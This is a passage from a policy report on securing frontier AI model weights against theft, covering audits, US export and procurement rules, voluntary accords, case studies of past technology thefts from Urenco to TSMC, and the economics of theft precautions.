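Auditors can see what a developer has good reason to hide from the public. Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the whole company, including its information security and the models it uses only internally. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and say nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

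These levels measure how far to trust an audit, while RAND's measure how strong an attacker the developer could stop. A certificate would need both, because an auditor might reach a very reliable conclusion that a company is only at SL2, or an unreliable one that it is at SL4. The conclusion also needs an expiry date, because a new data centre or a badly configured account can make it wrong within days.

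Companies usually pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial ties and wait before taking jobs in the industry, and would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that has overseen American company auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from a rule requiring audits.

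Auditors also create a security risk. They learn where a developer's defences are weak, and an intelligence service may find a small audit firm easier to break into than the developer. Auditors can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and taking no copies.

### The 2025 export rule on weights

The United States briefly had a rule that set security conditions for weights directly. The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in its last days, in January 2025. The framework put the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, under export control for the first time, using a new classification, ECCN 4E091. It was also to put "stringent security conditions" on storing such weights outside the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export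 Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Companies based in the US and certain allied countries could export weights without applying for a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

Like the later European Code, the rule left out open models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. As open models improved, fewer closed models would have needed protection.

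The rule would have done little to protect the weights most worth stealing. An export control applies when something leaves the country or reaches a foreigner, so a developer that kept its best model in an American data centre would not have had to meet the conditions for storing weights abroad.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of its obligations took effect. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls this a rescission, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, the result for developers was the same, and no general rule on protecting weights replaced it.

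### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The next federal control restricted who could use a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, even an employee in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Someone had reportedly found a way round the safeguards that blocked access to the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not distinguish foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. The department exempted some trusted users of Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

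The order did not change how weights are protected, but it showed how quickly the government can act. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The department could in principle make a licence conditional on the developer reaching a particular security level. A company with many foreign customers would find that condition hard to refuse.

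A court might strike down a condition like that. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have had that power. An American company with staff in Canada sued over the order. A rule on sending weights abroad would be easier to defend, because a file leaves the country.

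Such controls also burden foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. They compare the order to American control of satellite navigation, which led Europe to build its own system despite its alliance with Washington. A government that uses access as leverage too often may drive customers to open models or foreign suppliers.

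### Defence contracts

Congress has so far preferred to attach security requirements to government purchases. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, then add the framework to its contracting rules and contractor certification programme. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the framework will bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) adds that the Pentagon must weigh the requirements' costs against their benefits.

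Section 1512 requires a security policy for the AI systems that the Pentagon itself uses. The policy must cover risks including counterfeit parts, data tampering and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

A developer bound by security terms in a Pentagon contract could guard the model it sells under that contract and take less care of a newer one that it has not yet sold to anyone. The Pentagon also cannot use contracts to impose security on a developer that it has shut out. One example is Anthropic, which the government designated a supply-chain risk in 2026 because the company had tried to limit how its models could be used. Anthropic fought the designation in court.

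As of early December 2026, congressional leaders had yet to release the final defence act for fiscal 2027, according to Eastland. A draft from a House Armed Services subcommittee would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon. A separate bill on contractors that supply frontier models counts theft of model weights as a "covered incident". That would cover many thefts that California's definition misses.

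### Agency help and voluntary agreements

Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 act also requires the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance for developers on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to Lawfare. The NSA knows much more than any company about how such states operate, and developers can read its guidance for free. But they may ignore it, and it does not cover the cost of security measures such as a shielded building.

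More direct help could include warnings about particular hackers, vetting of key staff and tests by government teams. An earlier draft of the act proposed a public-private partnership to protect highly capable AI systems, according to GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. But the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so it may not disclose a software flaw that it wants to use.

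An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes this access subject to cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements and rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licensing.

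The government has kept the details of the scheme private. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that submitted models are to stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs and limits on employee access. If so, a model might be well protected for a month, but it would have existed for some time before the review, and a thief could take it then.

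The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its provisions for internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of the four commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) mentions theft or model weights. The closest is that companies should make sure their own models do not hack other people's systems.

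The signatories agreed to outside assessments of their controls, and they could choose to include protection against theft. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, so two companies with very different security could both pass their audits.

### Defence contractors and nuclear plants

Some American defence contractors fell short of security requirements when they were left to grade themselves. From the end of 2017, contractors that handled certain sensitive information had to meet 110 requirements, but for years the Pentagon mostly took their word that they did. Some signed the contracts without investing enough to understand the requirements or comply, according to Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security*. In 2021 a contractor called MORSECORP reported a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. A consultant it later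 hired put the score at −142. The company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the government's claims.

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which will include the AI framework under Section 1513. The programme sorts contractors into three levels according to the information they handle. Contractors at the lowest level only have to assess themselves. Many at the middle level need an outside assessment every three years, and Pentagon staff assess those at the highest. Freshfields points out that contractors that invested early gained an advantage over competitors. A firm rule can therefore reward companies for good security as well as punish them for poor security.

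A government could supervise frontier developers more closely than the Pentagon supervises its contractors. The Pentagon has to rely on private assessors because it has tens of thousands of contractors, but a small government team could visit every frontier developer several times a year. The Pentagon's three-year interval between assessments would also be too long for companies that build a new generation of models within months.

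Nuclear power is a stricter precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and inside help, and publishes only an outline of it. At least once every three years, the commission stages a mock attack on each plant to see whether the guards can stop it. The plant's owner pays for the guards, and the commission recovers most of its budget through fees.

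A design basis threat for AI developers would specify which attackers a developer has to stop, which Article 55 and SB 53 do not. The first draft could be based on RAND's levels, and the official version could change as AI makes hacking easier. The mock attacks would be red-team exercises with an official pass mark.

American rules don't require nuclear plants to be built to withstand an attack by an enemy state, because defending against one is the armed forces' job. Dividing responsibility this way would suit AI less well. Foreign armies seldom attack power stations in peacetime, but foreign hackers constantly probe American companies, and the armed forces cannot stop them at the border. A government that took responsibility for stopping the most capable attackers would have to work inside developers' networks, alongside their security staff.

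Nuclear operators also have to carry insurance, and they share a second layer of cover that pays out if the damage from an accident exceeds one plant's policy. A similar pool could pay for damage too large for one AI developer to cover. But only a handful of developers would contribute, so the pool would be small compared with a loss in the hundreds of billions.

### Cost to smaller firms

Strict security is proportionately more expensive for a small company, because the cost of buildings, guards and monitoring doesn't shrink with revenue. If the required level of security cost $100 million a year, that would be about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a company at California's $500 million threshold. Requiring the same security of every developer could push smaller ones out of the market and leave the largest with less competition.

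The problem with exempting small companies is that a start-up may train a model close to the frontier long before it earns $500 million, and a state looking for the easiest target would find it. It makes more sense to base the security duty on what a model can do, and to help smaller companies meet it. They could rent space in a data centre that already meets the standard, or receive a larger subsidy.

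A company that finds the duty too expensive can also avoid it by publishing the weights, which the European Code then no longer requires it to protect. Every increase in required security makes open release more attractive, so a government that considers the theft of a model too dangerous to risk needs to decide whether publishing it would also be too dangerous. Some companies that publish their weights told Fortune they worry that Washington's voluntary reviews might lead customers to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

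### State influence over developers

Officials who can decide whether a developer is secure enough can also use that power for other purposes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer question how voluntary the federal review is when the government can impose export controls on a model at any time. Anthropic showed officials its model before release and worked with them to reduce the risks, but still received the June order. A developer that depends on the NSA to guard its weights might hesitate to refuse a military contract or criticise the government.

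Secrecy makes this worse, because an outsider cannot tell a security decision from a political one. In September 2026 a coalition asked the president to publish the review framework and develop it in the open (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The criteria for choosing models, the grounds for a refusal and the right of appeal can be public even though some details of attackers and defences must stay secret, as they must for nuclear plants.

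Lawmakers can also assign security help to an agency that doesn't buy the developer's models or grant its licences, and forbid that agency to use what it learns for anything else. An independent auditor can confirm that a company meets the security standard without giving officials access to its research.

Developers would still be exposed to political pressure if security stayed voluntary. The June order relied on powers that the Commerce Department already claimed, and the department published no criteria for using them. Under a published standard, a developer could at least show a court that it had done what the law required.

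## What earlier technology thefts show

Governments tried most of these penalties and protections on other technologies before AI was worth stealing. Five well-documented thefts involved centrifuges for enriching uranium, control software for wind turbines, memory chips, trade secrets that Chinese army hackers took from American industry, and the manufacturing process for the most advanced chips. For each, it helps to know how well the owner guarded the technology, what penalty followed, whether the beneficiary kept what it gained, and whether anyone behaved differently afterwards.

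### Urenco's centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate out the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. In the early 1970s, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were developing the technology through the consortium Urenco. The Dutch partner passed some of its work to contractors. In May 1972 one of them, the Amsterdam engineering firm FDO, hired the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, according to a book extract published by Simon & Schuster.

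Strict rules already protected the centrifuge designs. *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021) recounts that in the 1960s the United States pressed the Netherlands and other countries to classify centrifuge technology, partly because it feared a foreigner would get hold of it. Under the treaty that established Urenco, all three governments were supposed to agree before anyone from another country saw such information, but Khan saw it anyway. The anti-nuclear group WISE International reports that a Dutch parliamentary commission concluded in 1980 that security at Urenco and FDO had been lax and that Khan had smuggled blueprints out of the country. Even after he left in 1975, his contacts could get him sensitive materials.

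The Dutch government may have had a chance to stop Khan. Ruud Lubbers, then economy minister, later told Dutch radio that he was told in 1975 that Khan was stealing secrets. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Lubbers claimed that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him and learn more. This is one politician's recollection, but Khan did go to Pakistan on holiday that year and did not return.

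In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. A chronology from the Carnegie Endowment (2005) records that he won an appeal in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not try again because they could not get a summons past Pakistani security and had no way to obtain the documents he had taken. Khan was still visiting the Netherlands in the 1990s, according to WISE International.

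A court did sentence one of A. Q. Khan's suppliers, the Dutch businessman Henk Slebos, in 1985. He had tried to send an American oscilloscope to Pakistan through the United Arab Emirates in 1983, after officials had warned him that he needed a licence. Stop Wapenhandel's *Key Khan network middleman convicted* describes Dutch export laws of the time as embryonic. The United States also penalised Pakistan by cutting off aid in 1979 over its enrichment programme, but resumed the aid in 1981 because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

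Pakistan kept the whole benefit of the theft. It built an enrichment plant from the stolen designs, switched to centrifuges of a German design that spun twice as fast, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to other countries, including Iran and Libya. Urenco stayed in business, so nearly all the damage fell on people outside the company.

By 1983, a valid conviction of Khan would have made little difference, because Pakistan already had the designs and would have kept them. Arresting him in 1975, before he left for Pakistan, might have made a large difference. In Linwei Ding's case, the FBI did act before the suspect left, searching his home the day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

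### AMSC's wind-turbine software

American Superconductor, now called AMSC, made software that regulates the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. Sinovel, a Chinese turbine maker, had contracted to buy more than $800 million of its products and services. Instead of paying, Sinovel recruited Dejan Karabasevic, who ran a department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. On 7 March 2011 he secretly downloaded the software's source code from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Austria, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*.

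Karabasevic was a senior engineer working on AMSC's own systems, so defences against outside hackers would not have stopped him. A rule requiring two people to approve any copying of source code might have prevented the theft.

Sinovel put software compiled from the stolen code into turbines in Massachusetts. The American firms that built those turbines helped investigators, so prosecutors had physical evidence inside the United States. They charged Sinovel, two of its managers and Karabasevic in June 2013, and a jury convicted the company in January 2018. The managers were in China and Karabasevic was in Serbia, and no US court has tried any of the three.

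AMSC lost more than $1 billion in share value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. The judge put AMSC's loss from the theft above $550 million but could fine Sinovel only $1.5 million. In 2016, Congress had introduced larger fines based on a secret's value, but they did not apply to a theft in 2011. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million and other victims $850,000. Caixin Global's *Sinovel to Pay More Than $50 Million in Trade-Secrets Case* (2018) reports that the settlement provided for payment in renminbi to AMSC's Chinese subsidiary, so the money did not have to leave China.

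AMSC took seven years to recover about a tenth of its loss. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the $57.5 million it received in 2018 was worth about $29 million at the time of the theft.

A company that foresaw this outcome would have had good reason to steal. If the code was worth $550 million to Sinovel, the theft would have netted it $490 million even if it had been certain to pay $60 million in fines and compensation. With a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $1.1 billion to deter the theft.

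Sinovel did suffer in other ways. BloombergQuint's *Sinovel Must Pay $59 Million as Punishment in Trade Secrets Case* quotes prosecutors' claim that it "fled from the United States" in 2013 to avoid them, giving up maintenance work there. It later declined at home too, and left the Shanghai stock exchange in 2020. But it also faced an accounting scandal and a weak market, so its decline is poor evidence of the prosecution's effect.

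### Micron's memory chips

In the third case, the US government used both a prosecution and a trade restriction against the same company within days, so the two can be compared. In 2016 the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC agreed to develop memory-chip technology for Fujian Jinhua, a new state-owned company in China. According to US prosecutors, engineers from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary took Micron's secrets with them when they moved to UMC. One had copied more than 900 files to external drives and a personal cloud account before he left. Ding later used the same kind of account, so a company that watched for large uploads to personal storage might have noticed either man.

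The Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List on 29 October 2018, and prosecutors announced charges against Jinhua and UMC three days later. UMC had customers and investors in the United States, so it had a lot to lose. In 2020 it pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, paid a $60 million fine, about 1 per cent of its revenue that year, and agreed to help prosecutors in their case against Jinhua.

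In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua after a trial without a jury. She found that prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, Bloomberg reports. UMC's guilty plea had established that UMC held stolen secrets, but prosecutors needed to connect Jinhua to the theft. Micron had settled with Jinhua before the acquittal, according to a company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges*.

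The listing had hurt Jinhua long before the verdict. It cut the company off from American components, software and technology, according to GDN Online's *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations*. Jinhua was finishing a plant that had cost several billion dollars and depended on American equipment. American suppliers withdrew their engineers, and UMC suspended its work on the project within days. In early 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Jinhua was preparing to halt production.

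The listing worked so well because it came before Jinhua had reached mass production. A chip factory needs machines, spare parts and visiting engineers for years. The same listing would have done much less to a plant already running smoothly on equipment from other countries. Jinhua still survived, and in 2024 *The Information* reported that it had joined a Huawei-led group developing memory for AI chips.

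Officials could act quickly because they did not have to prove a theft. The Commerce Department said it was concerned that Jinhua's production would threaten the American suppliers of memory chips for military systems. That concern would apply whether or not Jinhua had stolen anything, and an acquittal does not by itself remove a company from the Entity List. This was arguably unfair to Jinhua, which spent more than five years under the restriction before a court ruled on the evidence and found it not guilty. But if the government had waited for the trial, Jinhua might have become a competitor to Micron by the time it ended.

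UMC and Jinhua responded to Micron's lawsuit by bringing a patent case against it in China. In July 2018, a court in Jinhua's home province temporarily barred Micron from selling some of its products in China. A company with large sales there might reasonably decide to keep quiet about a theft.

### Charging Chinese army hackers

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with stealing secrets from American companies, including the metal producers Alcoa and U.S. Steel and the nuclear company Westinghouse. According to the indictment, the officers got into some of the networks with deceptive emails. China was not expected to hand the officers over for trial.

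The charges were part of a wider campaign. In June 2014, at the request of the United States, Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers find files on American aircraft. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions for hacking, and in September newspapers reported that he was preparing to use them against Chinese companies. On 25 September he and President Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial advantage.

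The security company FireEye then looked for a change in behaviour. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 262 successful intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Of these intrusions, 182 were in the United States. The number under way in a month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers said that China seemed to be keeping its promise.

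But almost half of the decline had happened by July 2015, two months before the agreement. FireEye concluded that the agreement was only one part of a change that had begun more than a year earlier.

American pressure could still explain much of the decline, since it began around the time of the indictment. FireEye found one group that broke into several American organisations until 2014, then apparently stopped targeting them but kept hacking victims in Taiwan, India and Japan. A group worried about American penalties might do that. Another group kept using the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States.

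Changes inside China fit the timing equally well. Xi was bringing military hacking under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign was punishing officers who used state resources for private gain. Some of the hacking before 2014 may have been work officers did on the side for profit, which Xi would have had his own reasons to stop. FireEye saw fewer intrusions in other countries as well as the United States, which also points to a cause inside China.

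Intrusions may have fallen less than FireEye's figures suggest. FireEye could see only the networks it had access to, mostly its customers', and would have missed hackers who had learned to hide their tracks better. Intruders also often go unnoticed for months, so some who were active in early 2016 had probably not been detected when FireEye published its report that June.

Whatever caused the lull, it did not last. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) dates the first reports of a new rise in Chinese hacking for trade secrets to late 2017 and early 2018. Some researchers thought the hacking had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In December 2018 the United States charged two men over a 12-year campaign that had begun before the agreement and continued after it, and accused China of breaking its promise. Twelve allies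 issued statements in support.

*The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018) called the US strategy of indicting Chinese hackers "a magnificent failure" when judged by its public aims. Goldsmith and Williams argued that travel bans and embarrassment for a few hackers were trivial next to gains worth billions of dollars to China. They also thought that charges could do harm, because a government that announces a large theft and then barely responds shows other would-be thieves that they have little to fear.

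They attributed most of the lull to better concealment and Xi's crackdown on unauthorised hacking. But they acknowledged that the new rise might partly reflect better detection, and that charges might work in combination with trade measures or secret operations. In 2020, when the United States charged Chinese hackers over the Equifax breach, Williams argued in a Brookings article that state-sponsored theft had not meaningfully diminished.

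Hinck and Maurer view the charges more favourably but expect them to deter little more. They counted 24 cases since 2014 against 93 foreigners with known or suspected links to a state. Police had arrested only 6 per cent of the people charged. If as many as one in ten state hackers faced charges, a hacker's chance of arrest would be 0.6 per cent. Even if everyone arrested served ten years, state hackers would serve an average of about three weeks each.

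Hinck and Maurer think the 2014 charges helped to bring about the 2015 agreement, although the threat of more charges did not enforce it. They also say charges expose hackers' methods, which helps defenders, and make life harder for contractors, who have more choice than army officers about whom they work for. A month after prosecutors unsealed charges against three employees of the Chinese security firm Boyusec, the firm disbanded. Hinck and Maurer compare charging hackers to policing organised crime, which never ends but can still reduce what criminals earn.

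The threat of sanctions may have mattered more in 2015 than the charges did, because sanctions could have hurt the companies that received the secrets. Goldsmith and Williams point out that by the end of 2018 the United States had not imposed sanctions on China for commercial hacking. Officials considered them again that December but held back, reportedly to protect trade talks. The State Department did not sanction Chinese companies under PAIPA, the law on trade-secret theft, until 2026.

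Even a temporary agreement could be useful for AI. If American pressure did cause a two-year lull, a similar one would outlast several generations of frontier models. A developer could use the time to finish security measures that take long to build, such as isolated networks and shielded buildings.

### TSMC's 2-nanometre process

TSMC of Taiwan makes the world's most advanced chips, including most of those used for AI, and its newest manufacturing process is called 2-nanometre. Chen Li-ming, an engineer, left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies some of TSMC's equipment. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information to help Tokyo Electron improve its machines and win more orders, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak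 case* (2026).

Chen's contacts logged in to TSMC's database remotely and photographed the screen with a phone, according to the Chinese news site iFeng. Photographing a screen leaves no record of a copied file, but TSMC still noticed irregularities and began an internal investigation. It reported the case to the authorities on 8 July 2025, up to two years after the first requests.

Prosecutors then moved quickly. They investigated in late July, got court approval to detain three suspects and charged them in August. They used the National Security Act, which since 2022 has set heavy penalties for stealing "national core key technologies". According to ABC Color's *Taiwán impone penas de hasta 10 años de cárcel* (2026), the category includes chipmaking processes more advanced than 14 nanometres, and prosecutors called this the first case to involve it.

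In April 2026 the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison. Three other former TSMC employees received six, three and two years. A Tokyo Electron employee who had deleted image files Chen had copied received a suspended ten-month sentence, according to AFP's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026). CNA's *台積電洩密案 前工程師陳力銘判10年、陳韋傑6年定讞* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last appeals on 30 July.

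Ding received less than a year for taking far more documents. The main reason is probably that US sentences for theft depend heavily on a provable loss, whereas Taiwan's depend on the type of technology. AP's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026) quotes the judge's view that Chen mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance". The Taiwanese courts also reached their first verdicts less than ten months after TSMC's report, whereas the verdict on Ding came two years after Google's report to the FBI.

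Taiwan could also punish Tokyo Electron, the company that stood to gain, because it had a subsidiary there. Prosecutors said the subsidiary had failed to supervise Chen properly, and investigators found TSMC secrets still in its cloud storage. The court fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), more than the NT$120 million prosecutors had asked for. The fine may be suspended if the subsidiary pays NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. Tokyo Electron stressed that neither the court nor its own investigation had found that it organised the theft.

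Any benefit to Tokyo Electron was probably small. TSMC said that the secrets had not reached anyone else and that the subsidiary was not a competitor. With annual sales of well over $10 billion, Tokyo Electron surely worried more about upsetting one of its most important customers than about the fine.

It is too early to say whether the sentences will deter others. In July 2026 prosecutors charged another former TSMC manager, also surnamed Chen, with copying 21 documents for a company he was setting up in China. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged spy network linked to the Chinese military. But *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026) dates the alleged copying to 2023 and 2024, before the arrests in the 2-nanometre case, so the charges do not show that deterrence failed.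 TSMC discovered this copying through an internal investigation too.

### Where AI differs

Stolen designs for a centrifuge or a chip are useless without a factory and people who can run it. Pakistan had the designs Khan stole by the end of 1975 but needed most of a decade to produce uranium suitable for a bomb. Other governments therefore had years to block its purchases, though they used that time poorly. The chipmaker Jinhua had not reached mass production more than two years after its agreement with UMC, and it still needed American machines when US officials restricted exports to it.

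A thief with a complete file of model weights and enough chips could use the model the same day. Among the five cases, AMSC's source code is the closest match to stolen weights, because Sinovel only had to compile it and load it into turbines. But the turbines stood in public places where other people could examine the software. An intelligence service could run a stolen model in its own building, where nobody outside would see it.

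Speed matters for penalties too. In all five cases, about two years or more passed between the first theft and the first official action against the company or state that stood to benefit. With open models about four months behind frontier models, a penalty that took two years would arrive long after a stolen model had lost most of its commercial value. It could still discourage the next theft, but it would take away little of the gain from the one it punished.

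The comparison works better for stolen know-how than for stolen models. Anyone who used Ding's files would still have needed engineers, chips and time, much as Jinhua needed machines and visiting engineers. A government that could cut off the supply of chips would have a good chance of reducing the benefit of the theft. This would work less well against a company that already owned the chips it needed, or against a state that wanted to run one stolen model on a modest number of chips.

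A stolen model is also much easier to pass on than a centrifuge. Khan's network had to make and ship thousands of parts, and in 2003 investigators intercepted some of them on a ship bound for Libya. A thief can send the model's weights to a second country over the internet in hours or days, with no parts for customs officers to find. The external loss could therefore grow much faster than it did after Khan's theft.

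### Thefts nobody detected

All five cases became public because someone noticed the theft, and thefts that people notice are unlikely to be typical. Suppose careless thieves commit 20 out of 100 thefts, and owners detect 80 per cent of those. Careful thieves commit the other 80, and owners detect only 5 per cent. The public would know of 16 careless thefts and four careful ones. Careless thefts would make up 80 per cent of known cases but only 20 per cent of all thefts.

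Known cases probably make penalties look more common than they are, since undetected thieves are never punished. They may also make security look worse than it is, because when security works there is usually no theft to write about, and companies rarely announce failed attempts. The study of East Germany's industrial espionage largely avoided this problem by using the spies' own records, but few governments leave such records behind.

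| Case | Security at the time | Penalty | Did the beneficiary keep the benefit? | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco's centrifuges, 1970s | Strict rules, poorly enforced | Four-year sentence in absentia, later overturned; US aid to Pakistan cut for about two years | Yes, entirely | Khan sold the technology to other countries |
| AMSC's turbine software, 2011 | A senior insider could download the code | $1.5 million fine and about $58 million in compensation, seven years later | Mostly, though Sinovel gave up its US business and later declined | No clear evidence |
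| Micron's memory chips, from about 2015 | Departing staff could take files | UMC fined $60 million; Jinhua put on the Entity List, then acquitted in court | UMC stopped the project; the listing set Jinhua back by years | Jinhua reportedly found new Chinese partners |
| Chinese army hacking, 2006–2014 | Deceptive emails worked | Charges against five officers, none of whom has stood trial; threat of sanctions | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Detected intrusions fell for a time, for disputed reasons, then rose again |
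| TSMC's 2-nanometre process, 2023–2025 | Internal checks found the leak, but only after up to two years | Up to ten years in prison; NT$150 million fine for the subsidiary | Probably gained little | Too early to tell |

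## Dividing effort between penalties and security

A government that wants to reduce AI theft has to decide whether to spend its next $100 million on catching and punishing thieves or on making theft harder. The choice depends partly on whether the two are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful, or substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other less useful. Nobody appears to have measured this for AI, but economists have studied similar questions for burglary and car theft.

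### Who gains from a precaution

*Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) distinguishes three effects of protecting property. A thief who gets in may take less, which Shavell calls theft reduction. A thief who can see the precaution may rob someone else instead, which is diversion. If everyone takes the precaution, theft becomes less profitable and thieves attempt it less often, which is deterrence.

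Burglars can see iron bars on windows from the street, so the bars divert them to other houses. A safe doesn't divert them, because they find it only after getting in.

Suppose all owners agreed to spend the same amount, *x*. Let *π* be each owner's chance of a break-in and *A* the amount a thief then takes, both of which fall as *x* rises. The owners would want to minimise *πA* + *x*, so they would keep spending until

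−*π*′*A* − *πA*′ = 1

The first term is what one more dollar of spending by every owner saves by making break-ins rarer, and the second is what it saves by reducing the amount taken in each. An owner deciding alone whether to buy a hidden safe ignores the first term, because one such safe among thousands of houses does not change how profitable burglary is, and so spends less than the group would want. When precautions are visible, the owner counts the benefit of diverting burglars to other houses instead of the benefit of deterring burglary overall, and may spend too little or too much.

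There are only a few frontier developers, so each has some effect on how profitable theft is, but each still has too little incentive to install hidden detection measures on its own. Suppose five developers could each install a hidden alarm for $10 million. Each alarm would save its owner $6 million by cutting thefts short. If all five installed one, thieves would also make fewer attempts, saving each developer another $8 million. A developer acting alone would save the $6 million and perhaps a fifth of the $8 million, which is less than the alarm costs. If all five acted together, each would spend $10 million and save $14 million. Hidden detection measures therefore suit an industry agreement or a legal duty.

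Shavell's model leaves out police and courts. It also treats theft as a transfer from victim to thief, not as a loss to society, and so implies that victims acting together would protect themselves too much. That reasoning does not apply to a stolen AI model that helps someone attack a hospital.

### Hidden and visible car trackers

The best evidence on hidden precautions comes from Lojack, a radio transmitter concealed in a car. When the owner reports a theft, police switch on the transmitter and follow its signal. Thieves can't tell from the outside which cars have one, so they are as likely to choose a protected car as any other.

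Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, used Lojack's arrival in different American cities at different times to estimate its effect on crime. According to the lecture slides *Lojack*, their data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994 and included local economic conditions, police numbers and the age of the population. Car theft fell sharply where Lojack was available, while other crimes hardly changed.

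NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that every three Lojack tracking devices in a central city prevented about one car theft a year. Thefts of cars with Lojack led to arrests three times as often as other car thefts. The buyer or the buyer's insurer received less than a tenth of the total benefit. Most of it went to other car owners, whose cars were stolen less often. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas, the benefit to society of an extra device was as much as 15 times its cost.

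After five years in a city, the Lojack tracker was in only about 2 per cent of cars. It could still have a large effect because many thieves sold cars to "chop shops", which broke them up for parts. If 3 per cent of cars have a tracker, a chop shop that handles 50 stolen cars a year has a 78 per cent chance of receiving at least one with a tracker. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack led police to 53 chop shops.

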